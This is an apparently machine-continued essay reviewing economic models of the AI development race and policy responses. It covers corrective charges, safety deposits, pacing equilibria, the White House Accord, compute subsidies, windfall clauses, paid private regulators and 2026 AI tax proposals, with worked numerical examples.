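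The formula omits the risk of catastrophe because developers already account for the danger to themselves. The regulator still needs to know that risk to choose the target date, and must also know how much an early finish is worth to a developer, which is hard to observe. The charge would be 1.4% if *κ* were half as large and 5.2% if it were twice as large. In the 25% scenario, where Gan needs a much weaker contest to explain the same speed, the charge would be about 0.5%.

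Collecting the charge would also be awkward, because the regulator would be demanding up to three quarters of a company's payoff just after that company had built systems that surpass human scientists. The regulator could instead charge for research computing as developers use it, but inspectors would then have to find very small amounts of hidden research, because these make a large difference when everyone is moving slowly. At the racing speed, moving another percentage point of computing power into research brings the finish forward by about three days, while near the common pace, moving just a hundredth of a percentage point brings it forward by about 40 days.

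Adding developers makes the race much more intense but barely raises the corrective charge. Gan finds that two developers would put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk. Four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. The charge that would hold them to the common pace is 2.4% with two developers and 2.6% with four. The temptation to finish a month early is much the same in each case, but with more rivals, each developer's restraint reduces the danger less.

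Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that market structure matters. They model firms that can race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the model, consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments.

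A charge of 2.7% would protect the developers from each other, but it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, because Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff. The rule also ignores what customers would gain from having better systems sooner. In the two-developer example, Gan's charge mainly corresponds to the 3 for business taken from a rival, and the regulator would still have to add something like the 6.

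### A shared loss that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would keep racing however bad the possible catastrophe would be for them. In the paper's model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, are close to being able to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes most of the gains.

Let *A* be the value of a successful system, *q* the probability of success and *I* the cost of deploying. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. If the system fails, each side loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are

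leader: (1 − *S*)*qA* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqA* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *A* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*). If *I* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.25, this threshold is 2.5, however large *D* is.

Suppose *D* is 10 and the system is worth 3. The leader expects to lose 1.2 and the follower 1.4, so each would rather lead, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. The leader deploys once the system is worth 2.5, but its expected payoff is positive only above 5, and the two developers' combined payoff is positive only above 6.25. Tan calls the range from 2.5 to 5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range. If *D* were 100, the leader would still deploy at 2.5 but would expect to lose money until the system was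 worth 35.

A deposit changes this comparison because only the leader can lose it. Tan proposes that a developer hand over capital before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond like those in the previous section, and get it back once the system proves safe. If the developer loses a deposit *d* when its system fails, the threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *q*)*d*) / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*).

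In the example, a deposit of 5 raises it from 2.5 to 5, which eliminates the suicide region. A deposit of 7.5 raises it to 6.25, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two rivals together.

In Tan's formula, the developer loses its deposit only if the system fails, but in Tan's description it loses the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Under the second rule, a deposit of 5 would raise the threshold for an uncertified system to 15. This rule is easier to enforce because the regulator can keep the deposit without waiting for a catastrophe or proving who caused it. But it doesn't deter a developer from deploying a dangerous system that the certifier has passed.

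If the winner takes everything, Tan finds that the deposit must be twice *D*, because the leader has to count both sides' losses. Tan accepts that no developer could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and recommends the largest feasible deposit. Sharing the gains would reduce the deposit needed. In the example with *D* = 10, the right deposit is 20 if the follower gets nothing, 7.5 if it gets a quarter and zero if it gets 40%. One way to share the gains is through windfall clauses, in which the winner agrees in advance to do so.

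The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that a developer that holds back will see its rival deploy an equally dangerous system. If each developer thinks its own system is safer, a larger catastrophe makes both more eager to deploy. Suppose the winner takes everything, *D* is 10, and a developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Leading then reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 1, which equals the cost of deployment, so it will deploy whatever its system is worth. Tan thinks this describes several AI executives, who have justified joining the race by saying that they would be more responsible than others. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would have more reason to hold back.

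Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of catastrophe, will not slow the race because the winner will still take everything. The formula suggests a less pessimistic conclusion. If the disaster convinced both sides that the chance of success was 50% instead of 80%, the threshold in the example would rise from 2.5 to 4 with no deposit and from 5 to 14 with a deposit of 5. The deposit helps by making the decision more sensitive to bad news about safety.

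### When developers hold back without a charge

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

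Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when firms that care only about profit would pace themselves. In their model, two firms can each change their development speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at the rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the rate *β* with its rival's.

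If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one slows, it also loses ground to its rival, and the cost to it is (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the hazard that the firms face when they race:

- If the hazard is below the first amount, both firms race.
- If it is between the two, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
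- If it is above the second, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.

For example, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so that the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the edge of safety each get 0.4 per unit of initial profit if both keep pace with safety, and 0.34 if both race. Either outcome can last. A firm that slows down while its rival is determined to race only gives up its lead. The firms therefore face a coordination problem, and a promise to slow down is believable if each firm expects the other to race if it breaks the promise.

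The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar pattern. When players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, they all choose unsafe development if the risk is below about 52% and safe development if it is above about 92%. Between these figures, either choice is stable as long as everyone makes it. The risk falls only on the player who takes it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ruins both firms.

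These results seem to contradict Tan's finding that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The models differ in what happens when one side stops. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so restraint achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can pause while its rival catches up, and after that both may keep to the safe speed. Gan's model falls between these: each developer can reduce the hazard a little by slowing down, but it chooses its speed once and cannot respond to what the others do. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold depends partly on that restriction.

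A charge can help in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though they do not study one. Suppose *α*, the rate at which profits grow with a firm's own capability, is 2, and the hazard is a constant 0.4 whenever a firm is ahead of safety. That hazard is too low for pacing. A tax that took a larger share of profits as capability rose could reduce *α*, and lowering it to 1.8 would make pacing possible. Ruling out a permanent race takes a much heavier tax, because *α* would have to fall below 1.2 even with a hazard of 0.6. A light tax may therefore be enough if the firms can coordinate, but not if each is convinced that the other will race.

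Pacing also requires firms to know what their rivals are building. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between a firm's internal development of a system and its release, during which the rival cannot see the system. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger secret lead. With the numbers above, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the second amount, but not even a very short one if the hazard is below the first.

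Tan is less sure that openness helps. Early in a race, inspections can reassure a developer that its rival is far behind, so it can take its time. Near the end, the slower developer may learn from them that it is about to lose everything, and may deploy an unsafe system first. This danger does not arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no final prize. Tan recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the gains.

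### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator examines them independently, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

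The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop. In Gan's model, it therefore would not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from finishing a month earlier. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

The audits could still reduce the risk by making developers do more safety work, but developers would also race faster, which would offset part of the benefit. If all three developers in the model had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up in response.

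These estimates do not measure how well the audits would work. An outside auditor could issue the safety certificates that Tan's deposits depend on. But the accord gives the companies no deposit to lose and does not require them to publish the audit results. A company that wanted to slow down would therefore get little new evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

An agreement between rival developers to slow down would raise a question of competition law, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. According to Gan, even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government charge has the advantage that each company can respond to it without any agreement with its rivals.

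Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the race to the common pace. If every developer published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider the whole danger of speeding up a shared frontier. This works only if they publish everything immediately. A developer that published late would have a head start, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also use whatever developers published.

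### A charge in one country only

A government usually has authority over only some of the developers in a race. Suppose the two developers from the start of this section are in different countries, and each country would suffer half the harm from a catastrophe. Tax revenue stays in the country that collects it, so each country's total is its developer's pre-tax earnings minus half the expected harm. The table shows this total for one country, called the home country, when the choice is between no tax and a tax of 9 per unit.

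| | The other country taxes | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Home country taxes | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Home country does not | 3 | 0 |

Both countries are better off if both tax than if neither does. But whatever the other country decides, the home country is better off by 1.5 without the tax. If it could choose any rate, it would choose 3 per unit, to cover its own half of the harm. That rate would have no effect, because its developer would still go to *x* = 1 to take business from the foreign rival.

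The world as a whole still gains when one country acts alone, though the gain goes to the other country. Gan's model suggests that if one of the three developers slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. Milder restraint by one developer achieves a similar fraction of the reduction from an equally mild common rule. If one developer reduces its research share to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

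When one developer holds back, its rivals may either speed up or slow down. In Gan's model, the first small step of restraint by one of three developers makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times the rest of a firm's value, and slow down if it is worth more. One reason they might slow down is that a developer whose rival has dropped back already has a better chance of winning, so it has less to gain from hurrying.

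*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic about restraint between countries. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. This measure leaves out the catastrophe itself, so it assumes that restraint has no benefit. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard can sustain pacing, and they think this might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

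Developers may also move to an untaxed country, as discussed in the first section. Faivre and Cen warn that AI taxes may weaken a country's competitiveness, especially taxes tied to a location, such as corporate income tax or a tax on domestic data centres. A charge on every developer that sells in the country would be harder to escape by moving and would also cover foreign rivals. It would have little effect on a foreign developer that has few customers there, or one whose government funds its part in the race.

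## Subsidies for safety and the price of compute

Every developer in a race needs computing power, or compute. A government that changed the price of compute, by taxing chips or subsidising cloud services, would therefore affect how developers compete and how much safety work they do. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether more expensive compute makes a race safer. The "safety tax" in their subtitle is the performance that a developer gives up to make its system safe, not a tax collected by a government.

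### When dearer compute helps

In the model, two developers buy compute at the same price and divide it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

odds of safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

The variable *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly its effects grow. If the safety tax *θ* is zero, better performance does not make safety harder to achieve. If it is 2, doubling performance divides the odds of safety by four.

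A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the two developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but if either developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each loses *d*.

Suppose a higher price makes a developer buy half as much compute for both safety and performance. Less safety work divides the odds of safety by 2^*α*, while lower performance multiplies them by 2^(*θβ*). If developers are identical, the higher price therefore makes the race safer when *θβ* exceeds *α* and more dangerous when *θβ* is below *α*. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations and calculations support the version given here.

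The table shows one case on each side. In both, *α*, *β* and *d* are 0.5, and *A* and *B* are chosen so that the risk of disaster is 19% at the original price. The price then quadruples.

| | No safety tax (*θ* = 0) | High safety tax (*θ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought for safety | Falls 65% | Falls 78% |
| Compute bought for performance | Falls 78% | Falls 60% |
| Each developer's odds of safety | From 9 to 5.3 | From 9 to 10.6 |
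| Risk of disaster | From 19% to 29% | From 19% to 16.5% |

When the safety tax is high, developers cut safety work more than they cut performance work, but the race still becomes safer because their systems are less capable and therefore easier to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues think a substantial safety tax is probably more likely, which would favour more expensive compute. But they also cite evidence against a substantial tax, a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. That finding is about how chatbots answer questions, so it is weak evidence on whether more capable systems will be harder to control.

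Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size described in the previous section, even though it always brings AGI sooner in their model. A regulator that taxes compute to improve safety could therefore do harm if it misjudges the technology or the market. The tax would also make useful AI more expensive, which Jensen and colleagues leave out because they look only at the risk of disaster.

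### Cheap compute for one developer

A regulator might instead offer a compute discount to one developer, as cloud companies already do for favoured partners. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can make the risk of disaster as small as the regulator likes. The discount puts the developer so far ahead that its rival can hardly compete. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

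The rival must also become safe, since in the main version of the model a loser can cause a disaster too. The rival does become safe if *θ* is above zero, because it largely gives up on performance, which makes its system less dangerous. If *θ* is zero, the rival's system remains a threat however weak it is.

The discount may have to be very large. The next table uses the high safety tax from the previous example, and its last column gives the cost to the public as a multiple of the prize.

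| Subsidy | Favoured developer's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19.0% | 0 |
| 50% off all compute for one developer | 55% | 19.4% | 0.06 |
| 90% off all compute for one developer | 64% | 19.0% | 0.45 |
| 99% off all compute for one developer | 74% | 16.6% | 4.0 |
| 50% off safety compute for both developers | No favourite | 17.8% | 0.08 |

A 50% discount makes the race slightly more dangerous, and a 90% discount only brings the risk back to its original level. At 99%, the public spends four times the value of the prize to reduce the risk by 2.4 percentage points. These figures would change under other assumptions, but a government with a limited budget should not assume that a small version of this policy would have a small benefit.

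The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance earns more money even without a rival, the favoured developer has a reason to keep improving performance, and Jensen and colleagues accept that their finding no longer strictly holds in that case.

### Which developer to help

When the regulator can't afford an overwhelming subsidy, it has to choose carefully which developer to subsidize. Jensen and colleagues first consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. Which one the regulator should subsidize depends mainly on the safety tax.

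When the safety tax is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the more productive one widens its lead, and the other neglects safety to keep up, so it is better to subsidise the less productive one. When the tax is higher, two evenly matched developers both neglect safety, so it is better to subsidise the more productive one and ease the competitive pressure on it. When the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

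If only the winner can cause a disaster, the losing developer's desperation matters less. Helping the more productive developer is then better than helping the less productive one at every positive safety tax, though helping nobody may be better still.

Helping whichever developer cares more about safety often fails. Suppose one developer correctly believes that safety is hard to achieve, while the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner of their race can cause a disaster, the regulator should help the cautious developer when the gap between their beliefs is large enough, but may do better to help the complacent one when the gap is smaller. If the loser can also cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer may be wrong even if the gap is large.

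A developer may also be cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was better to help the cautious developer's less cautious rival. The cautious developer would do a fair amount of safety work anyway, whereas a reckless developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up. Giving the reckless developer a lead removes some of the pressure to do so. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety, since it would not race for the prize.

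Some experimental evidence supports this concern about the developer left behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people who were behind in a simple race game chose unsafe development more often. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the race was short.

Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their advice about whom to help also depends on quantities that no regulator can measure well, including the safety tax itself.

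### The market power a subsidy creates

A subsidy that makes one developer safe by removing its competition also gives that developer market power. In the textbook case of a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve and no production costs, high prices destroy a quarter of the possible gains from the product and leave customers with only a quarter. If a catastrophe would destroy 20 times the possible gains, losing a quarter of them is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. The loss would rarely be worthwhile to prevent ordinary harms.

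This comparison leaves out politics. A government that had made one company dominant might find it hard to regulate that company later, and developers would lobby to be chosen.

Competition also has mixed effects on when firms deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their systems are technologically similar, or to wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments. They judge timing by what would maximise the firms' joint profits, so their benchmark does not include everything the public cares about.

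*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which looks at consumer welfare instead of safety, finds that compute subsidies help consumers only if the costs of compute or of preparing data are already relatively low. When these costs are high, measures that promote price competition among the businesses using AI models help consumers more.

Another approach, which Jensen and colleagues suggest for future research, is to offer a developer cheap compute in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety. The developer would earn the discount through safety work, and the regulator could offer the same contract to rival developers.

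### Subsidising only the safety work

The last row of the earlier table shows why such conditions matter. Halving the price of safety compute for both developers cuts the risk from 19% to 17.8% at a cost of 0.08, without favouring either developer. When there is no safety tax, the same discount lowers the risk from 19% to about 15%.

But the regulator has to know what developers do with the compute. If developers could pass off all their performance work as safety work, they would get all their compute at half price, and the risk in the high-tax example would rise to 20%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Genuine safety research can also make systems more capable.

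The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research. In both examples above, taxing performance compute to pay for a discount on safety compute would reduce the risk. A tax on all GPUs is easier to collect, but it also raises the cost of safety work for developers that don't receive the money.

A subsidy also has to take compute from other uses, at least until suppliers build more. Gan considers a single regulated developer in the takeoff scenario from the previous section and asks whether the compute should come from its customers or its capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during that period, and the developer does more of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. In the scenario that starts with a 25% risk, the risk falls to 14%.

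Taking the compute from capability research would slow progress and give safety research more time. But customers would then wait longer for the finished system and for the compute freed by finishing it. If customers could use most of that freed compute, Gan finds it cheaper to take the extra safety compute from them at first. If they couldn't, some of the safety compute should come from research.

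Developers have sometimes promised to set aside some of their own compute for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent systems. Such pledges cost the public nothing, but they give developers no new incentive to follow through. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

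For everyday failures such as bad advice or toxic answers, who should receive a subsidy also depends on who would otherwise do the safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Both the supplier and the businesses can pay for safety training. The supplier tends to do too little of it because its fees don't capture all the benefit to the businesses.

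If the businesses do some safety training of their own, a modest subsidy to the supplier does not make the final products safer, because the supplier does more safety training and the businesses cut back theirs by an equivalent amount. In that case, the government should subsidise the businesses. If they do no safety training, it should subsidise the supplier.

In Tsoy's model, halving businesses' cost of safety training raises their investment as much as doubling the extra costs they bear from accidents, for example through fines. With one plausible value for how quickly training reduces accidents, either policy raises investment by 59% but cuts avoidable accidents by only 21%. Fines reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies need public money. The model excludes catastrophes, which may cost far more than any fine could reflect.

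Even very successful safety research may not stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises linearly as capabilities pull ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as developers can advance capabilities. Cheaper safety work makes the race less dangerous, but each developer may still race because it expects its rival to.

### Giving away the winnings

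Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes winning less valuable, which weakens the competition to win that Gan treats as one reason developers hurry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that the clause can lead developers to give up speed for safety.

The paper builds on a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses its safety *s*, the probability of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between developers. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

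If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the rival must choose *s* − Δ to overtake it. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the rival, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The rival overtakes if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

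Now suppose the winner must donate a share *τ* of the prize. Let *w* measure how much the developers dislike this, from 0 if a donation is as good to them as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. They then behave as though enmity were

*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*).

If *w* is 0.2, a pledge of about 65% reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader chooses full safety. The leader keeps less of the prize but no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87. Both would sign, because the rival's expected payoff also rises, from 0.2 to 0.70.

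The clause works only if developers care where the money goes. If *w* is 1, enmity stays at 0.5 and the chance of disaster at 60%, while a 65% pledge cuts the leader's payoff to 0.14. This is the case for a company that cares only about its own profits and would be left with nothing if it lost or if a disaster occurred. It would cut as many corners to win 35% of the prize as to win all of it. Making the clause compulsory, as a tax on the winner's profits, would not change this.

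Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and developers don't yet know their capabilities, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Two developers would both gain by pledging the entire prize if *w* is below about 0.42. With five developers, the limit rises to 0.67, so they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to donating their own winnings.

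Once developers know who is ahead, the leader may object to the agreement. A leader with an advantage of at least *e* already chooses full safety, so it would only lose money by signing. But a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would still gain from a suitable clause at any *w* up to 0.71. Bova and colleagues take this as evidence that developers would often stand by an early agreement.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020. In their design, it takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a developer from benefiting while others pay, but it also lets a single company block the agreement. They also recognised that the winner might have become powerful enough to break its promise.

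### Paying the people who check

Subsidies can also go to inspectors. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how to pay these regulators so that they do their job well.

In one example, a company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Against a safe rival, it expects to earn the equivalent of 0.6 of the prize, allowing for its earlier finish. Acting safely would earn it only 0.5, so it neglects safety. A thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching such a company and slowing it to half the safe speed. This lowers the expected gain from neglecting safety to 0.44, so the company acts safely.

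Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not make them thorough, because companies can see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave. Thorough inspection costs the regulator 1, so a bounty of, say, 1.2 would more than cover it if the regulator caught an unsafe company. But companies act safely under a thorough regulator, so it collects no bounty and loses 1. Companies under a careless regulator neglect safety, but it catches none of them and loses nothing, so regulators learn to be careless.

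Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay the regulator 1.2 for each company it oversees and take the money back if it misses unsafe conduct. A thorough regulator then earns 0.2 after costs, because its presence makes companies safe. A careless one earns nothing, because companies exploit it and the government takes the payment back. More generally, if companies respond in this way, the payment must exceed

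(extra cost of being thorough) / (1 − *q*²),

where *q* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If *q* were 0.5 instead of zero, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

Paying regulators too much can also backfire. If the gains from speed are so large that companies neglect safety whatever the regulator does, a regulator paid 1.2 stops inspecting thoroughly. A regulator paid more than about 2.8 would keep inspecting thoroughly and slow down companies whose risks may be worth taking. Bova and colleagues see the lower-paid regulator's stopping as an advantage over direct government inspection, which would continue regardless. In their illustration for language models, with a 50% risk and a fourfold gain in speed, private regulators would mostly cause overregulation.

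That illustration counts only the companies' own gains and losses. Bova and colleagues find that regulation is much more valuable once harm to the public is, for example, a fifth as large as society's benefit from getting the technology early. When the risks are catastrophic, as in most of the models above, it would be a weakness for a regulator to stop checking when companies ignore it.

The scheme also needs a government that can discover what private regulators missed, so it still requires public expertise. And companies may offer regulators more than the government does. In the example, the prize is worth 100 on the same scale as the regulator's pay, so a company that escapes detection gains about 10 by neglecting safety, while an honest regulator earns 0.2. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to collusion, though they expect it to be harder with many private regulators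 than with one. If regulators miss a catastrophic danger, taking back a payment of 1.2 afterwards would make little difference.

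## AI taxes and fines proposed or in force in 2026

Most AI taxes that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 were meant to share the gains from AI or to replace the revenue that governments lose when machines take over jobs. They may also affect safety, because they change how much a developer earns from further development. But a tax corrects the incentive to take risks only if a developer owes more for a more dangerous system.

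Faivre and Cen distinguish three aims of an AI tax: discouraging a harmful activity, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm should be tied closely to that harm (see the first section). A tax on profits or shares may work better for redistribution.

### Taxes on profits and automated labour

In its 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI recommended "increasing reliance on capital-based revenues", such as taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. It also recommended measures aimed at "sustained AI-driven returns" and a tax on automated labour. City AM gives no rates for any of these. The taxes are meant to make governments less dependent on taxing wages, and OpenAI would combine them with incentives for firms to retain and retrain workers.

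A tax on profits alone would not change the level of development in the running example. At a rate of 50%, the developer keeps half of 12*x* − 6*x*², which is still greatest at *x* = 1. The government collects 3, and the public still faces an expected harm of 6. The level of development would also stay the same at any other rate below 100%, or under a tax on profits above some threshold, as long as the developer keeps part of each extra dollar.

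Faivre and Cen think such excess-profit taxes may suit the risks of very large models, because the taxes fall on the firms that gain most from building them. They accept that these taxes do not put a price on any particular harm.

A profit tax can affect whether a developer starts a project. Suppose a developer has a set-up cost of 4 that it cannot deduct from its taxable profits. It would start if it could keep 6, but not if it could keep only 3. Deterring the developer benefits society in the running example, where a project at *x* = 1 is worth nothing even before the set-up cost. But the tax would also deter a developer with a harmless system, whose project would be worth 2 after the set-up cost.

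The government could give a profit tax a corrective effect by exempting developers that stay within a limit on *x*. In the example, a developer exempt at *x* = 0.5 would keep 4.5 there, but only 3 at *x* = 1 after a 50% tax, so it would stop at 0.5. Any tax rate above 25% would be enough. The government would have to measure *x* and choose the right limit, as it would for the discontinuous tax that Guerreiro and colleagues describe.

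A tax on automated labour would depend on how many workers a system replaces, which is a poor measure of its danger. A system that answers customers' calls may replace thousands of people but pose little risk of catastrophe, while one that helps a few people design a biological weapon may replace nobody.

### A levy of half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill published by the office of Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026, would make large AI companies pay a tax in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the US Treasury, which would then own half the company. If the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. A company that underpaid would have to raise the Treasury's stake to 60%.

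The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* notes that the levy would also cover companies such as Nvidia, Dell and Tesla.

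In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American more than $1,000 a year (the monthly figure in Reason's headline is a mistake). Reason doubts the $7 trillion estimate because the levy would probably reduce the companies' value. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law.

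If the original shareholders still made the decisions, the levy would work much like a 50% profit tax and leave *x* at 1, except in how it treats new investment. Suppose the developer's 12*x* − 6*x*² is revenue of 12*x* minus costs of 6*x*², and it sells new shares to cover the costs. Private shareholders together receive only half of the revenue, or 6*x*, but the new investors need the whole 6*x*² back. The original owners are left with 6*x* − 6*x*², which is greatest at *x* = 0.5.

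This is the right level, but only by coincidence, because the levy would have the same effect on a developer whose system was completely safe. A developer could also avoid the effect by borrowing the money and repaying the loan before sharing the profits with the Treasury. It would then choose *x* = 1 again.

The bill could reduce danger more directly through the votes that come with the shares. A seven-member commission would cast them, and its goals would include public safety, worker welfare and the companies' solvency. Its representatives on each board could put these goals ahead of profit. Half the votes would normally be enough to block a decision, so the commission could stop the developer in the example from going beyond 0.5.

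It would choose *x* = 0.5 only if it counted private shareholders' earnings as well as the fund's half of the earnings and the public's expected harm. If it counted only dividends, it would choose *x* = 1, where the fund receives 3, over *x* = 0.5, where the fund receives 2.25. If it weighed only the fund's half of the earnings against all of the public's expected harm, the net result would be −3*x*², and it would choose no development.

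Critics have mostly worried about the first case. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* objects that the public would come to depend on the success of companies whose growth harms it in other ways. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* lists skewed government incentives as a concern about both Sanders's levy and the voluntary government stakes in AI companies that President Trump was exploring.

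The bill could also be less useful for safety because it forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This might prevent the commission from slowing all the leading developers together. In Gan's model of the race, slowing all of them reduces the risk much more than slowing one.

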